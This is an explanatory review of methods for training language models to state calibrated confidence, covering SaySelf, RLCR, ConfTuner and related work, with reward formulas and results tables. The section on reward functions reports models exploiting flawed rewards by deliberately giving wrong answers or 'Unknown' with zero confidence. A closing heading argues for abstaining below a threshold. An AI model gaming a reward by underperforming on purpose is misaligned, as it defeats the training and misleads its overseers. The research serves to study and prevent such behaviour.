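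Readers may also trust a stated number too much, since "87%" looks like a measurement. The 2024 paper on faithful uncertainty argues for words over numbers, partly because people find words more intuitive and partly because words can describe the source of the doubt. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) suggests a stricter policy of teaching models to express doubt when unsure but never to express certainty. This would prevent misplaced assurances such as "I'm certain", but it wouldn't stop people from reading an unhedged answer as a confident one, as participants who saw default explanations tended to do.

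The reader can also be a program, which isn't affected by grammatical person or the length of an explanation. Yona and colleagues expect faithful uncertainty to matter even more in such systems, where it could also be used to decide when to search. But if a program compares stated confidence with a threshold, that confidence needs to be calibrated, and faithfulness doesn't guarantee calibration.

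## How Xu et al. (2024) trained a model to state and explain its confidence

To train a model to state calibrated confidence, researchers need example answers labelled with the right confidence level. Knowing that an answer was correct doesn't show whether the model should have been 60% or 90% sure of it, so much of the work is estimating how likely the model was to be right on each question.

### Labels from groups of similar questions

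Lin et al. (2022) made this estimate for GPT-3 from groups of similar questions. They wrote 21 arithmetic tasks, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, and divided them into groups by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each group, and they labelled all 100 answers with the percentage it got right. If it got 19 right, every answer was labelled "Confidence: 19%", including the correct ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the existing model further) on about 10,000 of these labelled examples, all involving addition or subtraction.

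They also tested the trained model on two other kinds of question. On questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for token confidence and 0.341 for a constant figure fitted to the training questions. Token confidence does badly on such questions because the model spreads its probability over many right answers, so each one gets a low probability. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, which was no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than token confidence (0.104). The training therefore carried over only partly to new kinds of question.

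Lin and colleagues pointed out a flaw in group labels. GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label even though it is easy. They thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but they used labelled examples because these were easier to set up through OpenAI's interface.

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave each question its own confidence label and then added reinforcement learning. They objected that questions in a group are not equally hard, so a shared label is wrong for many of them. They also criticised R-Tuning, an earlier method that adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to each answer, because two labels can't distinguish 60% confidence from 90%. Measuring how often sampled answers agree gives finer figures, but it takes extra samples for every question. SaySelf does this sampling only before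 training, and the trained model states its confidence in a single reply. Most of the experiments used Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 that is small and old by current standards.

### Stage one: labels and explanations from 100 samples

The training questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that usually require combining several facts. Xu and colleagues took 90,000 of them and put each through the same steps:

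1. Mistral-7B answered the question 100 times, writing out its reasoning. The temperature was 1.2, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random than usual.
2. Another model, Instructor, converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers grouped responses that were at least 0.9 similar on this measure.
3. They picked one response at random from each group and checked whether it contained the answer listed in HotpotQA. If none did, they dropped the question.
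4. They divided the size of the group with the right answer by 10 and rounded it to a whole number. If 80 of the 100 responses were in that group, the confidence label was 8 out of 10.
5. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared the selected responses and wrote one to three sentences, in the first person, about what the model was unsure of.

The instructions for GPT-4 include an example with the question "Sky High starred the actress who is married to which actor?" The correct response, with a 6% share, names Kelly Preston and her husband, John Travolta. Incorrect responses naming Kristen Bell have a 33% share, and those naming Kelly Clarkson have 17%. Dividing the correct response's 6 by 10 and rounding gives a confidence label of 1. The sample explanation expresses doubt about which actress was in the film, giving Kristen Bell "a high probability" and Kelly Clarkson "some probability". The finished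 training example would contain the answer "John Travolta", this explanation and a confidence of 1.

A reader of such a reply would know which fact to check. But in the example, the model gives one answer while explaining that another is more likely. And few people would call 33% a high probability, so the wording of the explanation can be miscalibrated even when the number is right.

The confidence labels can be too low because the researchers grouped whole responses, including the reasoning, so responses with the same right answer can fall into different groups. If 40 responses reach that answer one way and 30 another, the label could be 4 or 3 when it should be 7. The scale supposedly runs from 1 to 10, but the formula gives 0 when the correct group has four or fewer responses.

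Dropping questions with no right response probably matters more. Xu and colleagues did this to avoid training the model on wrong answers. But the dropped questions include any to which Mistral-7B gives the same wrong answer every time, where the correct confidence would be zero. The first stage therefore has no examples of the errors that sampling agreement fails to catch. GPT-4 writes the explanations from disagreements between samples, so they can't reveal these errors either.

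The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the finished examples. Each example gives the reasoning and answer, then the explanation, then a sentence such as "My confidence is 8". The number comes last so the model can draw on its own explanation when producing it.

### Stage two: reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, the model's confidence figures tended to be too similar to each other, with right answers getting too little confidence and wrong answers too much. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to spread them out. The model answers a question and states its confidence, a program checks the answer, and a formula turns the two into a reward. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, then makes replies that earned more than expected more likely, and limits how far the model can change in one step. The reward is

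reward = 1 − 2 × (correct − confidence)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and any answer with 50% confidence earns 0.5.

This reward is a reversed and rescaled Brier score, so for a given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence. However, a wrong answer with zero confidence also earns the full reward of 1. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classes the plain Brier score among the rewards that a model can exploit by answering wrongly on purpose.

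Xu and colleagues compared their reward with a simpler one that many people might try first. It pays the stated confidence if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. If the true probability of being right is p and the model states r, the expected reward is

p × r − (1 − p) × r = (2p − 1) × r

For any given p, this is a straight line in r, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. If p is above 0.5, the model earns most by stating 100%, and if p is below 0.5, by stating zero. These are the expected rewards when the true probability is 0.6:

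| Stated confidence | SaySelf's reward | Naive reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A model that learned the naive reward perfectly would state 100% confidence whether an answer had a 51% or a 99% chance of being right. Its stated confidence would be binary, much like the sure and unsure labels that Xu and colleagues wanted to replace.

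### Calibration error and accuracy

Xu and colleagues tested the trained model on HotpotQA and on five datasets it had not seen in training. TruthfulQA has questions that invite false answers, StrategyQA has true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, and FEVER has statements to check against Wikipedia. HaluEval tests for hallucination, and ParaRel has differently worded questions about the same facts.

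Xu and colleagues compared SaySelf with six other methods, all on Mistral-7B. Three need no training: asking for a confidence from 1 to 10, measuring sampling agreement, and asking the model whether its answer is correct. The other three are R-Tuning, training the model to state its sampling agreement, and training it on Lin and colleagues' group labels, adapted to clusters of HotpotQA questions. The table gives the calibration error they reported for each, where lower is better.

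| Method | HotpotQA | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | FEVER | HaluEval | ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 0.667 | 0.344 | 0.536 | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.513 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.383 | 0.520 | 0.396 | 0.454 | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| Asking if correct | 0.552 | 0.496 | 0.438 | 0.466 | 0.308 | 0.507 |
| R-Tuning | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.448 | 0.401 | 0.278 | 0.680 |
| Trained on agreement | 0.383 | 0.431 | 0.413 | 0.397 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
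| Group labels | 0.360 | 0.364 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.582 | 0.463 |
| SaySelf | 0.356 | 0.337 | 0.391 | 0.370 | 0.266 | 0.327 |

SaySelf has the lowest error on every dataset. On HotpotQA, its error is 0.356, compared with 0.667 for the model that was simply asked for a number, but part of that difference comes from better answers. SaySelf got 36% of the questions right and the other model only 16%, so the same high confidence would give the other model a larger error. SaySelf's error is less than 0.01 below that of the next-best method on HotpotQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, and the gap is sizeable only on ParaRel. Group labels, which Xu and colleagues criticised, gave an error within 0.004 of SaySelf's on HotpotQA.

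SaySelf's advantage is clearer in discrimination. On HotpotQA, it had an AUROC of 0.716, while group labels had 0.504, about the same as chance. SaySelf beat all six other methods on every dataset, with scores from 0.607 to 0.732, but it reached 0.70 only on HotpotQA and HaluEval. Yona and colleagues found that 0.70 is the lower end of the usual range for confidence signals.

Training the model to state its confidence did not seem to reduce its accuracy much. SaySelf answered between 36% and 84% of questions correctly across the six datasets. Sampling was more accurate on four of them, but it requires several answers per question. Xu and colleagues also repeated part of the comparison with Llama 3 8B on three datasets, and SaySelf again had the lowest calibration error on each.

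For all of these figures, the researchers counted a response as right if the listed answer appeared anywhere in it. This rule can accept a response that mentions the right name in its reasoning but settles on another, and it can reject a right answer that is worded differently. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so guessing should get about half of them right, but four of the six comparison methods scored between 37% and 45%. This is probably because the string match failed to recognise some replies, although the results don't prove it. The researchers used the same rule to pick the right answers for the labels and to decide the rewards in training.

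### Removing parts of the method

To see which parts of the method mattered, Xu and colleagues trained versions without them. These are the HotpotQA results:

| Version | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.356 | 0.716 | 35.9% |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.370 | 0.652 | 37.1% |
| No explanations in stage one | 0.375 | 0.493 | 36.5% |
| No explanations or confidence in stage one | 0.506 | 0.526 | 34.1% |
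| Naive reward in stage two | 0.613 | 0.514 | 37.2% |

Reinforcement learning lowered the calibration error only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.356, but improved AUROC more. Most of the gain in calibration came from the labelled examples in stage one.

Removing the explanations from stage one had a more surprising effect. The calibration error rose by only 0.02, but the model's stated confidence no longer distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC below 0.5 on all six datasets. One possible reason is that writing down the competing answers helps the model choose a number, just as writing out the steps helps it solve a problem. If so, the explanation is useful even to someone who reads only the number. However, the result comes from a single small model, and it is odd that training with a reward for honest confidence did not restore any of the ability to distinguish them.

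A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which here would be 0.63. The model trained with the naive reward did about as badly as this predicts, with an error of 0.61. On every dataset except HaluEval, its error was within about 0.03 of its share of wrong answers, so it seems to have stated high confidence almost everywhere. It would have received a higher reward on HotpotQA by stating zero confidence on the many questions it was likely to get wrong, so training also failed to find the best policy for that reward.

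### Whether the explanations match the model's doubts

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations describe real disagreements in the model's answers, which is a test of faithful uncertainty rather than calibration. For each of 100 questions from each dataset, they sampled several responses and asked GPT-4 to rate, out of 10, how well the model's explanation accounted for the differences between the responses.

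SaySelf scored highest on five of the six datasets: 8.3 on HotpotQA, 8.6 on TruthfulQA, 7.8 on FEVER, 8.5 on HaluEval and 7.4 on ParaRel. Its lead over the next best method was 1.6 on HotpotQA but only 0.2 on FEVER and ParaRel. On StrategyQA, SaySelf scored 5.5, while the model trained on sampling agreement scored 8.1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the true-or-false format, which usually leaves only one or two distinct responses to explain.

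One of their examples gives a good explanation. The question was when the town with the Howard Centre was founded as a garden city, and the model's explanation identified the centre's location as uncertain. It listed Letchworth, founded in 1903, and Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920, with Cambridge as an unlikely third. All three places had appeared in the model's sampled answers. A reader can resolve most of the doubt by looking the centre up on a map.

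GPT-4 also wrote the explanations that SaySelf was trained on, so it is not an independent judge and may rate text in its own style more highly. To check its ratings, two PhD students rated 200 cases using the same instructions, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with GPT-4's. This supports the scoring, but no one tested whether readers could use the explanations to decide which answers to trust.

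### What the calibration figures measure

The calibration errors are harder to interpret than they look. Xu and colleagues print a formula for ECE that takes the absolute difference between confidence and outcome for each answer and averages these differences:

ECE = average of |correct − confidence| over all answers

The formula leaves out the usual step of sorting answers into bins by confidence, so it computes a mean absolute error. Mean absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because it favours extreme confidence reports over honest ones.

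In the earlier hundred-question example, the exact model states the true chances of 90%, 50% and 20%, so its ordinary ECE is zero, but the printed formula gives it a score of 0.304. Rounding 90% up to 100% and 20% down to zero would improve that score to 0.24, even though it would make the model's confidence less accurate.

By the same formula, a model that always states 100% confidence has an error equal to its share of wrong answers, and one that always states zero has an error equal to its share of right answers. The second row below shows the lower of these two errors for SaySelf's own answers.

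| | HotpotQA | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | FEVER | HaluEval | ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaySelf's reported error | 0.356 | 0.337 | 0.391 | 0.370 | 0.266 | 0.327 |
| Always 0% or always 100% | 0.359 | 0.465 | 0.404 | 0.461 | 0.158 | 0.368 |

If the reported errors were computed with the printed formula, SaySelf did barely better on HotpotQA than a model that always states 0% confidence, and clearly worse on HaluEval than one that always states 100%. The problem would then lie mainly in the error measure, because a constant confidence is useless to a reader, while SaySelf's AUROC shows that its confidence is informative.

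If Xu et al. in fact grouped the answers in the usual way, the measure is sound but the results are poor, because an ECE of 0.356 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 36 percentage points on average. The guide to their released code names the script behind the result tables, evaluate.py, but doesn't give its formula. The published figures could therefore have been calculated either way, so it isn't safe to compare them with ECE figures from other work.

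A later test used the ordinary, grouped ECE. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, retrained SaySelf on three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared it with their own method, which applies the Brier score to the probabilities of the possible confidence numbers. These are the ECE figures on HotpotQA:

| Model | Before training | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.336 | 0.041 |
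| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.421 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.554 | 0.103 |

SaySelf reduced the error on all three models but left a good deal of overconfidence. Average AUROC over five datasets was almost the same as before training for Llama (0.592 both times) and Qwen (0.619 against 0.616), and rose from 0.522 to 0.574 for Ministral. None of the three models showed the large gain in discrimination that Xu and colleagues found on Mistral-7B.

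This comparison is probably somewhat unfair to SaySelf, because Li and colleagues reused the original training data, whose labels and explanations describe the uncertainty of the model that produced the samples. A label of 8 in that data is weak evidence of how often Llama 3.1 would get the question right. But making new labels would take a lot of computation, since the original set took 9 million sampled responses. ConfTuner used 2,000, and it trained in 4 minutes, while SaySelf took 120. Li and colleagues argue that labels from sampling add random noise as well as computation, and their results suggest that a model can learn calibrated confidence without them.

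### Untested uses

Xu and colleagues suggest that a model could use its explanations to decide when to call an outside tool, such as a search engine, or when to ask the user a clarifying question. They tested neither use. They also did not let the model withhold an answer when its confidence was low, so they report no selective risk or coverage.

The closest experiment in Xu et al. used SQuADRUN, a dataset that mixes answerable questions with ones that have no answer in the accompanying text. SaySelf's average confidence was 74% on the answerable questions and 50% on the others, a gap of 24.4 percentage points. The next largest gap was 13.0 points, from asking the model whether its answer was correct, and group labels produced almost no gap. Despite its lower confidence on unanswerable questions, SaySelf still gave its answers to them, on average, an even chance of being right. The averages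 also don't show how many answers to each kind of question a given confidence threshold would block.

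## Reward functions that make honest confidence the best policy

Reinforcement learning changes both a model's answers and its stated confidence, so a reward meant to improve one can damage the other. For example, SaySelf's reward for honest confidence can make the model's answers worse.

### Rewarding only right answers

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. A wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states 5% or 100% confidence, so the reward doesn't favour accurate confidence.

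*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The training data was a version of HotpotQA that supplies paragraphs with each question but often leaves out one or both of the relevant ones. After training on 20,000 of these questions, the model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence every time would also have an ECE of 0.37, its share of wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what the trained model scored, so the lower ECE isn't evidence that its confidence became more informative. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

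Two other studies found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on mathematics but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on other subjects. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) report that it fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on mathematics but rose from 0.34 to 0.48 on other subjects.

### The flaw in a purely quadratic reward

SaySelf's reward, 1 − 2 × (correct − confidence)², favours an honest report for any given answer. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward for that report is

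p × [1 − 2(1 − p)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − 2p²] = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

If the model honestly states its chance p of being right, its average reward is the same for p and 1 − p, so an answer certain to be wrong earns as much as one certain to be right. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 60% confidence earns 0.52 on average, while giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence earns 1. Even an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns only 0.905 on average. The model therefore gets more reward for a nonsense answer than for its best one, although its stated confidence is honest in every case.

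Damani and colleagues repaired this by adding a reward for being right. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

reward = correct − (correct − confidence)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − confidence)², and a wrong one earns −confidence². If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting p as the confidence gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Reporting r instead lowers this to p² − (r − p)². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right.

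| Chance that the answer is right | Squared error only (SaySelf) | Logarithmic score only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.58 | −0.61 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.52 | −0.67 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.82 | −0.33 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The repair works only if the squared error doesn't count too much relative to correctness. If it counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. On those questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more, because it earns 0. Tan and colleagues proved that the squared error can have at most the same weight as correctness, which is the weight RLCR gives it.

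RLCR's reward is also related to the threshold scores for abstaining, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and an abstention earns 0. Suppose a model has many readers with different thresholds, and each reader uses an answer only if its stated confidence c is above their threshold t, and otherwise treats it as an abstention. If we average their scores with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold, a right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c², which is RLCR's reward. The model is therefore learning to serve all these readers at once, with more weight on those with low thresholds.

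### The logarithmic reward

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score instead. The model receives a reward of ln(confidence) if its answer is right and ln(1 − confidence) if it is wrong. Both rewards are zero or negative, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%.

The logarithmic reward has the same flaw as the quadratic one, as the table shows. An honest report earns the maximum, 0, both when the answer is surely right and when it is surely wrong. Adding 1 for a right answer doesn't fix this, because the expected reward stays below 0 until p reaches about 0.65, so a surely wrong answer still scores better than one with a lower p. Damani and colleagues proved that their repair works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, but logarithmic penalties are unbounded. Tan and colleagues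 avoided the problem by giving the logarithmic term a smaller weight, and suggest keeping stated confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

Rewarding Doubt avoids the flaw in a different way. During training, the model first writes its answer, then generates its confidence in a separate step. The reward applies only to the confidence tokens, so the training never directly encourages a wrong answer.

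### Whether models exploit the flaw

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct with different rewards to see whether it would learn to answer wrongly on purpose. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
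| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and double squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

With the squared error or the logarithmic score alone as the reward, accuracy was at most 0.03% on every dataset tested. With the two flawed combinations, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on hard questions, where giving up should in theory earn the highest reward. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

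Models don't always learn to exploit the flaw, however. Doubling the squared error barely changed accuracy on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, but reduced it to almost nothing on the harder DeepMath. SaySelf's accuracy on HotpotQA fell by only about one percentage point during reinforcement learning, possibly because the model had already been trained on labelled examples and the training method limited the size of each update.

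A reward without the flaw can still work badly. Tan and colleagues also tested one that amounts to averaging the threshold scores with equal weight on each. In theory, it rewards both accuracy and honesty, but on DeepMath's easy questions the model's accuracy was 33%, compared with 53% with the correctness reward. This may be because a right answer earns little more than a wrong one when the stated confidence is low. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns about 0.11 more, compared with 0.20 more under RLCR. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gains little reward by getting better at them.

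### Results with RLCR's reward

In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness reward, while AUROC was 0.69 and 0.50, respectively. Accuracy was almost equal, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the correctness reward. After training on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was again almost equal.

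RLCR also has the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, so the researchers tested the effects of the reward and the analysis separately. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write this analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Skipping the analysis also cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

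Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward as RLCR: 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Accuracy on factual questions rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.358, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 36% for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model's confidence partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

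Guo and colleagues define strongly overconfident errors as wrong answers with confidence above 0.7. These fell from 88.6% to 3.9% of all errors, or from about 580 to 25 per thousand questions, although the total number of errors barely changed, from 655 to 642. However, they also say that a language model sorted the errors by reading the reasoning and ignoring the confidence, so it isn't entirely clear how they calculated the percentages.

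RLCR sometimes produces a less accurate model than the correctness reward does. Lee and Lee trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It got 59.5% of mathematics questions right after training with the correctness reward, but 52.1% after training with RLCR. The proof that RLCR rewards accuracy applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

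The paper's method, RL-ARC, recovered some of the loss. It has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if the two confidences differ, and when the answer is wrong, it loses reward for being confident in the reasoning. This raised accuracy to 56.7% and lowered ECE from 0.29 to 0.25.

### Training answers and confidence separately

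RLCR applies one reward to the whole reply, including the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. Several other methods apply the confidence reward only to the stated confidence, so that the model can't earn more by changing its answers.

Rewarding Doubt does this with the fixed answers described above. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA to state a confidence from 0 to 10. Its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, compared with 0.113 and 0.821 for sampling agreement. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, although training the confidence could have changed the answers too, since the same model produces both. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B and rose slightly with the three Qwen and Gemma models they tested.

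ConfTuner, the method Li and colleagues compared with SaySelf, needs no reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, the method reads the probability it assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to 100 and calculates

loss = Σ (probability of stating i%) × (correct − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of stating 90% confidence and a 30% chance of stating 20%. The loss is the average squared error, 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.579, which the method calculates directly from the probabilities instead of having the model state its confidence many times. Li and colleagues proved that the expected loss is lowest when the model always states the available number closest to its true chance of being right.

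Across five datasets, ConfTuner reduced average ECE from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama was also trained with ConfTuner to state confidence in GPT-4o's answers, and its average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own statements.

A third method, CoCA, has the model state its confidence before it answers. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the confidence tokens and the answer tokens separately. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The penalty on the confidence is the squared difference between the stated number and the share of right answers in a group of replies to the same question. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct's ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. Stating the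 confidence takes only about ten tokens, so a system can decide what to do with a question before generating an answer.

### Learning from the spread of sampled answers

CoCA's target is the share of right answers in a group of replies. Other methods use the spread of the answers themselves.

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question and measured how widely their meanings varied. They used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts this spread into a probability of error. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B Instruct to state that probability, with a reward that falls in proportion to the absolute gap between the stated number and the target. The absolute gap works here because the target is a probability, not an outcome of 0 or 1, so the model gets the highest reward by stating the target.

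On the two trivia datasets used in training, ECE fell from 0.420 to 0.072, compared with 0.157 for a model trained on the squared error between confidence and outcome. The squared-error model had a slightly higher AUROC (0.834 against 0.815), so the new targets gave better calibration than squared error but did not rank answers better.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's answers without using stated confidence. Its method, CSR, keeps the usual reward for being right and adds a reward for right answers that agree with other samples and wrong answers that disagree with them. RLVR gives every wrong answer a reward of 0, so a model can keep repeating the same mistake. CSR should make repeated mistakes rarer and agreement a better sign that an answer is right.

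With CSR, Llama 3.1 8B's average ECE over four datasets fell from 0.173 to 0.108, and its AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.834. RLCR's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.163 and an AUROC of 0.702. However, CSR was less accurate than RLVR on HotpotQA (27% versus 31%). CSR's confidence also comes from comparing several answers, so a reader who sees only one reply gets no warning that it may be wrong.

### Confidence in the question or in the answer

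A model's success rate on a question is the same for every answer it gives to that question. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, CoCA's target confidence is 60% whether the answer that follows is right or wrong. Jenane and colleagues' targets also depend only on the question. Such targets are enough to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model, but they don't help a reader choose between two answers to the same question. A good AUROC doesn't rule out this problem, because confidence that depends only on question difficulty can still separate right from wrong answers across a dataset of easy and hard questions.

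RLCR's reward depends on the individual answer, but the trained model may still base its confidence mainly on the question. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on other datasets, where the model was too confident in contradictory answers. Confidence based on the question would produce this result, but so would general overconfidence.

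Another of their tests suggests that the confidence does contain some information about the answer. They sampled several answers to each question and took a vote, weighting each answer by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. If the confidence had been the same for every answer to a question, the weights would have made no difference.

Yu and colleagues found a separate problem in Llama 3.1 8B after RLCR training. Its stated confidence varied between replies that gave the same answer in different words, so some of the variation in confidence across replies to the same question was noise.

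### Collapse to a few values

Wang and colleagues found that models tend to state a few high numbers before training and keep doing so afterwards. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of replies to mathematics problems stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and the push towards a particular number is

(probability of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

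If a model states 30% confidence only once in a thousand replies, training pushes it very little towards that number, even when 30% is the right confidence. ConfTuner's loss has the same weakness in principle, because it also multiplies each number's error by the probability that the model states it.

For example, after Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

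The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each reply is halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the replies are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which keeps the average target at 60%.

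Most questions are easy or very hard for the model, so 61% of these targets are exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore selected equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns its confidence from all the examples but its reasoning only from those with right answers, so it doesn't learn to copy mistakes.

The table shows ECE for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics with four methods, before and after adding CalibSFT. DCPO (Ma et al., 2026) is another method that separates reasoning from confidence.

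| Method | Mathematics | With CalibSFT | Other subjects | With CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |

CalibSFT also raised AUROC for every method and slightly raised average accuracy. It wasn't a substitute for reinforcement learning, since using it alone lowered AUROC on other subjects from 0.657 to 0.612. In this comparison, methods that separate the answer from the confidence had no clear advantage. Without CalibSFT, Rewarding Doubt and CoCA had a lower ECE than RLCR on other subjects but a higher one on mathematics.

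### Weak transfer to new datasets

Models often become overconfident again when the questions differ from those in training. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on six other datasets. That was still much better than the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness.

Transfer also depends on the new dataset. After training on trivia, Rewarding Doubt reduced ECE on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, ECE was 0.282 before training and 0.293 after. AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, so the model had become better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, even though its stated confidence was still about as far from its actual accuracy. Recalibration could correct this, but it needs labelled examples, which a user with a new kind of question usually doesn't have.

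Jenane and colleagues' sampling-based targets gave the best transfer result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their trivia-trained model had an ECE of 0.032. The model trained on the squared error had 0.333, no better than the untrained model's 0.322. Both trained models had an AUROC of 0.67, so they separated right from wrong answers equally well, and the advantage came entirely from the overall level of stated confidence. They tested transfer only on GSM8K, and that level may have matched the model's accuracy there partly by chance.

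On new datasets, RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR, at 0.19 instead of 0.28 for the Llama model and 0.17 instead of 0.22 for Qwen3-8B. CalibSFT brought the ECE of all four methods in the table to between 0.17 and 0.19 on other subjects. With either remedy, stated confidence on unfamiliar subjects still differed from accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points on average.

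## The case for declining to answer below a threshold

Even after training, a model's stated confidence on unfamiliar subjects often differs a lot from its accuracy, so readers who take the figures at face value will accept many wrong answers. If the system instead abstains below a threshold, readers have no figure to interpret. The developer sets the threshold beforehand by testing it on questions with known answers, which readers can rarely do themselves.

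### An answer withheld cannot be misread

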